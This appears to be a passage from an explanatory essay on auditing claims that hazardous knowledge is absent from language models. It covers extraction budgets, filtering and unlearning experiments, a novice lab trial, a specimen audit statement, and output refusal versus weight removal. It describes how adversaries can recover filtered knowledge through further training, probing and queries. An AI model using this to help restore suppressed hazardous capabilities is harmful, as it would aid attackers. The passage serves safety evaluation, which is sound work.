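An auditor can make a statistical claim if she samples people instead of programs. Suppose she picks 30 people at random from some population, such as graduate students in a relevant field, and gives each of them the model and the same budget. If they work independently and all fail to extract the fact, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 10 percent of that population would succeed. With 300 failures and no successes, the figure drops to about 1 percent. But the result only covers what people in that population could do with the methods they knew at the time. It doesn't cover an unusually skilled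 adversary, or anyone who later learns a better method.

### Budgets lose their force

The cost of extracting a fact from a model also changes over time. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Nobody has shown that extraction costs fall at the same rate, but the estimate illustrates how quickly they might change.

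In the earlier example, a lock has 40 switches and a model's weights reveal the positions of 12 of them. Suppose an adversary has a fixed budget that buys 2²⁰ attempts today, and the price of an attempt falls by a factor of eight every year.

| Years from now | Attempts she can afford | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2²⁰ | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
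| 1 | 2²³ | 0.0008% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2²⁶ | 0.006% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 2²⁹ | 0.05% | 100% | 99.95 |
| 7 | 2⁴¹ | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With a margin of one percentage point, the setting counts as absent from the model today. In less than six months it will no longer count as absent, even though the weights won't have changed. After seven years it will count as absent again, because the adversary will be able to open the lock without help.

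The developer could state the budget in computing operations instead of money. Falling prices then wouldn't make the claim false, but they would let more potential attackers exceed the budget.

Progress in reasoning has a similar effect when F follows from harmless facts. A better reasoning model may find a shorter route from the premises to F, so an adversary can do more with the same budget. If the premises are public, this mostly raises the baseline, since she can use the better model without the model under test. But if the model under test is her only source for one of the premises, better reasoning makes it more useful to her. The developer therefore has to consider what other people's future models could do with the information in the model under test.

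### Measurements that come with a budget

Some experiments already report results in roughly this form. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), after filtering out biology text that stood in for hazardous knowledge. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of documents from the main training data. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

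O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much further training as methods applied after the original training could. Because the experiment ended before the knowledge came back, it gives a lower bound on how much further training the models can withstand. The researchers don't consider that bound very high. The further training took about 17 hours on two processors, and they note that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The hazard-proxy datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

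Their work also shows why the baseline matters. The biology test offers four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25 percent, but always choosing the longest option scored 46 percent. An auditor who used 25 percent as the baseline might have credited a model with biology knowledge when it had only picked up on patterns in the options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

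The filtered models could still answer questions about a passage when the researchers put it in the prompt. This doesn't contradict a claim of absence, because the passage supplied the answer. But the claim gives little assurance about an adversary who already has the right documents and only needs help using them.

Glarou and Jaggi, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, continued until the filtered models caught up. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one:

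| Weights in the model | Filtering whole documents | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | Filtering documents, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The conclusion depends on how much medical text the adversary is assumed to have. With one million tokens, the largest model remains less capable than the unfiltered one only if its developer used suppression. With three million, none of the four methods keeps it less capable. These are small amounts, since even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the text the model was originally trained on.

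Here 100,000 tokens could undo the filtering, while 300 million were not enough for O'Brien and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, filters and subjects, and they measured different things. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it can answer questions about medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's longer runs fit this explanation. Their largest suppressed model trained on several times as much text as it needed to match the unfiltered model on articles, but it was still worse at medical questions than the model that had only been through filtering. An auditor therefore has to specify what counts as recovery.

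The units used to report filtering results can also make them seem more reassuring than they should. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine for a model with 1.8 billion weights, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered text could reach the same level with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. But these figures compare ways of training a model from scratch, and an adversary would start from the finished model. In Glarou and Jaggi's version of token filtering, a model with about a billion weights needed only 230,000 tokens of further training to catch up on medical articles.

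In all these experiments, the further training used text about the missing subject, so it could have taught the models new facts. The amounts of training show how readily a model learns a subject, not how much information about it the model already contains. Deeb and Roger retrained on unrelated facts, so their high recovery rates are better evidence of what was still in the weights.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

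A developer can also test whether a model helps people do something dangerous by running a trial with people. In a trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with access to language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. In the group with the models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

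This design closely matches the bounded definition. The novices' time was the budget, the internet was the side information, and the group without models provided the baseline. But so few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The result is therefore consistent with the models having no effect or nearly doubling the success rate.

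A claim with a margin of one percentage point would need a much larger trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 7 percent, researchers would need about 9,500 people in each group.

The trial also didn't test whether facts were absent from the models. Novices may fail because they lack manual skill, even if a model answers all their questions. An expert with the same model, or a novice with a later model, might get much further.

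### A statement that an auditor could defend

An auditor can still make a useful claim if she includes everything that the claim depends on. Here is a specimen with invented numbers, in which founding dates from a private archive stand in for hazardous facts:

> We tested one model, identified by a checksum of its weights, on the founding years of 4,000 local clubs drawn at random from a private archive. Each question offered four years that were equally likely beforehand. We tried three kinds of extractor: asking the model questions, reading answers from its hidden layers, and training it further on the founding years of other clubs. Each extractor had access to the weights, 4,000 processor-hours, 10 million words of text and the public web as it stood on 1 October 2026. The best extractor, which we selected using separate questions, was right 25.9 percent of the time. The best method we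 found without the model, using the same resources, was right 25.2 percent of the time. We are 95 percent confident that this extractor's advantage across the archive is below 3 percentage points. This statement covers these extractors for adversaries with up to 1,000 processor-hours, and it expires on 1 April 2027. We make no claim about other extractors or other kinds of fact.

The auditor tested with four times the computation stated in her claim. If the computation needed for extraction falls by a factor of five to ten each year, it will fall by a factor of about two to three in the six months before the claim expires, so the fourfold margin is somewhat larger than needed. The margin doesn't protect against a new kind of extractor, so her claim lists the extractors she tried.

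A test with a large budget doesn't always support a claim about a smaller one, as the lock shows. This one does, because even with 4,000 hours the method without the model did little better than guessing. An adversary with 1,000 hours and the same extractors can do no better than someone with 4,000, and she can always guess without the model, so the model can't give her much of an advantage.

The statement is much weaker than a claim that the model contains no information about the founding dates, because the weights might determine every date in a form that none of the three extractors could read. The auditor also had thousands of similar questions with known odds from the archive, whereas a hazardous subject may consist of a few dozen facts that differ greatly in how easily people can guess or deduce them. With only 40 questions instead of 4,000, chance alone could produce a difference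 of more than 15 percentage points.

### Is it enough to control what the model outputs?

Some people argue that all this is unnecessary, because if a deployed model reliably refuses to reveal hazardous facts, it doesn't matter whether they are still in its weights. Ren and colleagues lean towards this view for harmful knowledge.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept that the main risk in many deployments is that users will see certain content, and that preventing this is often sufficient. But they argue that removing the influence of training data is a different goal, and that a model can score well on a fixed set of questions while retaining some of that influence. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model could refuse to answer every question from that collection but keep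 the general skill it learned from the solutions.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without specified data. They concede that a retrained model may still answer the questions, because the same information may appear elsewhere in its training data. So by their definition, the specimen statement isn't about unlearning, but it does meet their broader demand that researchers state what they guarantee and what they compare it with.

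*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports its distinction between a model's outputs and the capabilities behind them. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it learned much faster than the English-only model. A network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The results were similar for arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

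Lee and colleagues turned this into a method. They first suppress the unwanted ability, then train a new network on the suppressed model's outputs. The new network resisted relearning much better than the suppressed model, in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. But the method takes far more computation than suppression alone, because the developer has to train a network from scratch.

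Whether controlling outputs is enough depends largely on who has the weights. If the developer keeps them private, an adversary can only send queries, and a system that refuses reliably might meet the bounded definition for a stated number of queries. The auditor could then write a statement much like the specimen, specifying that the adversary has a limited number of queries and no access to the weights. The statement would no longer apply if the weights leaked or the developer published them, even before its expiry date.
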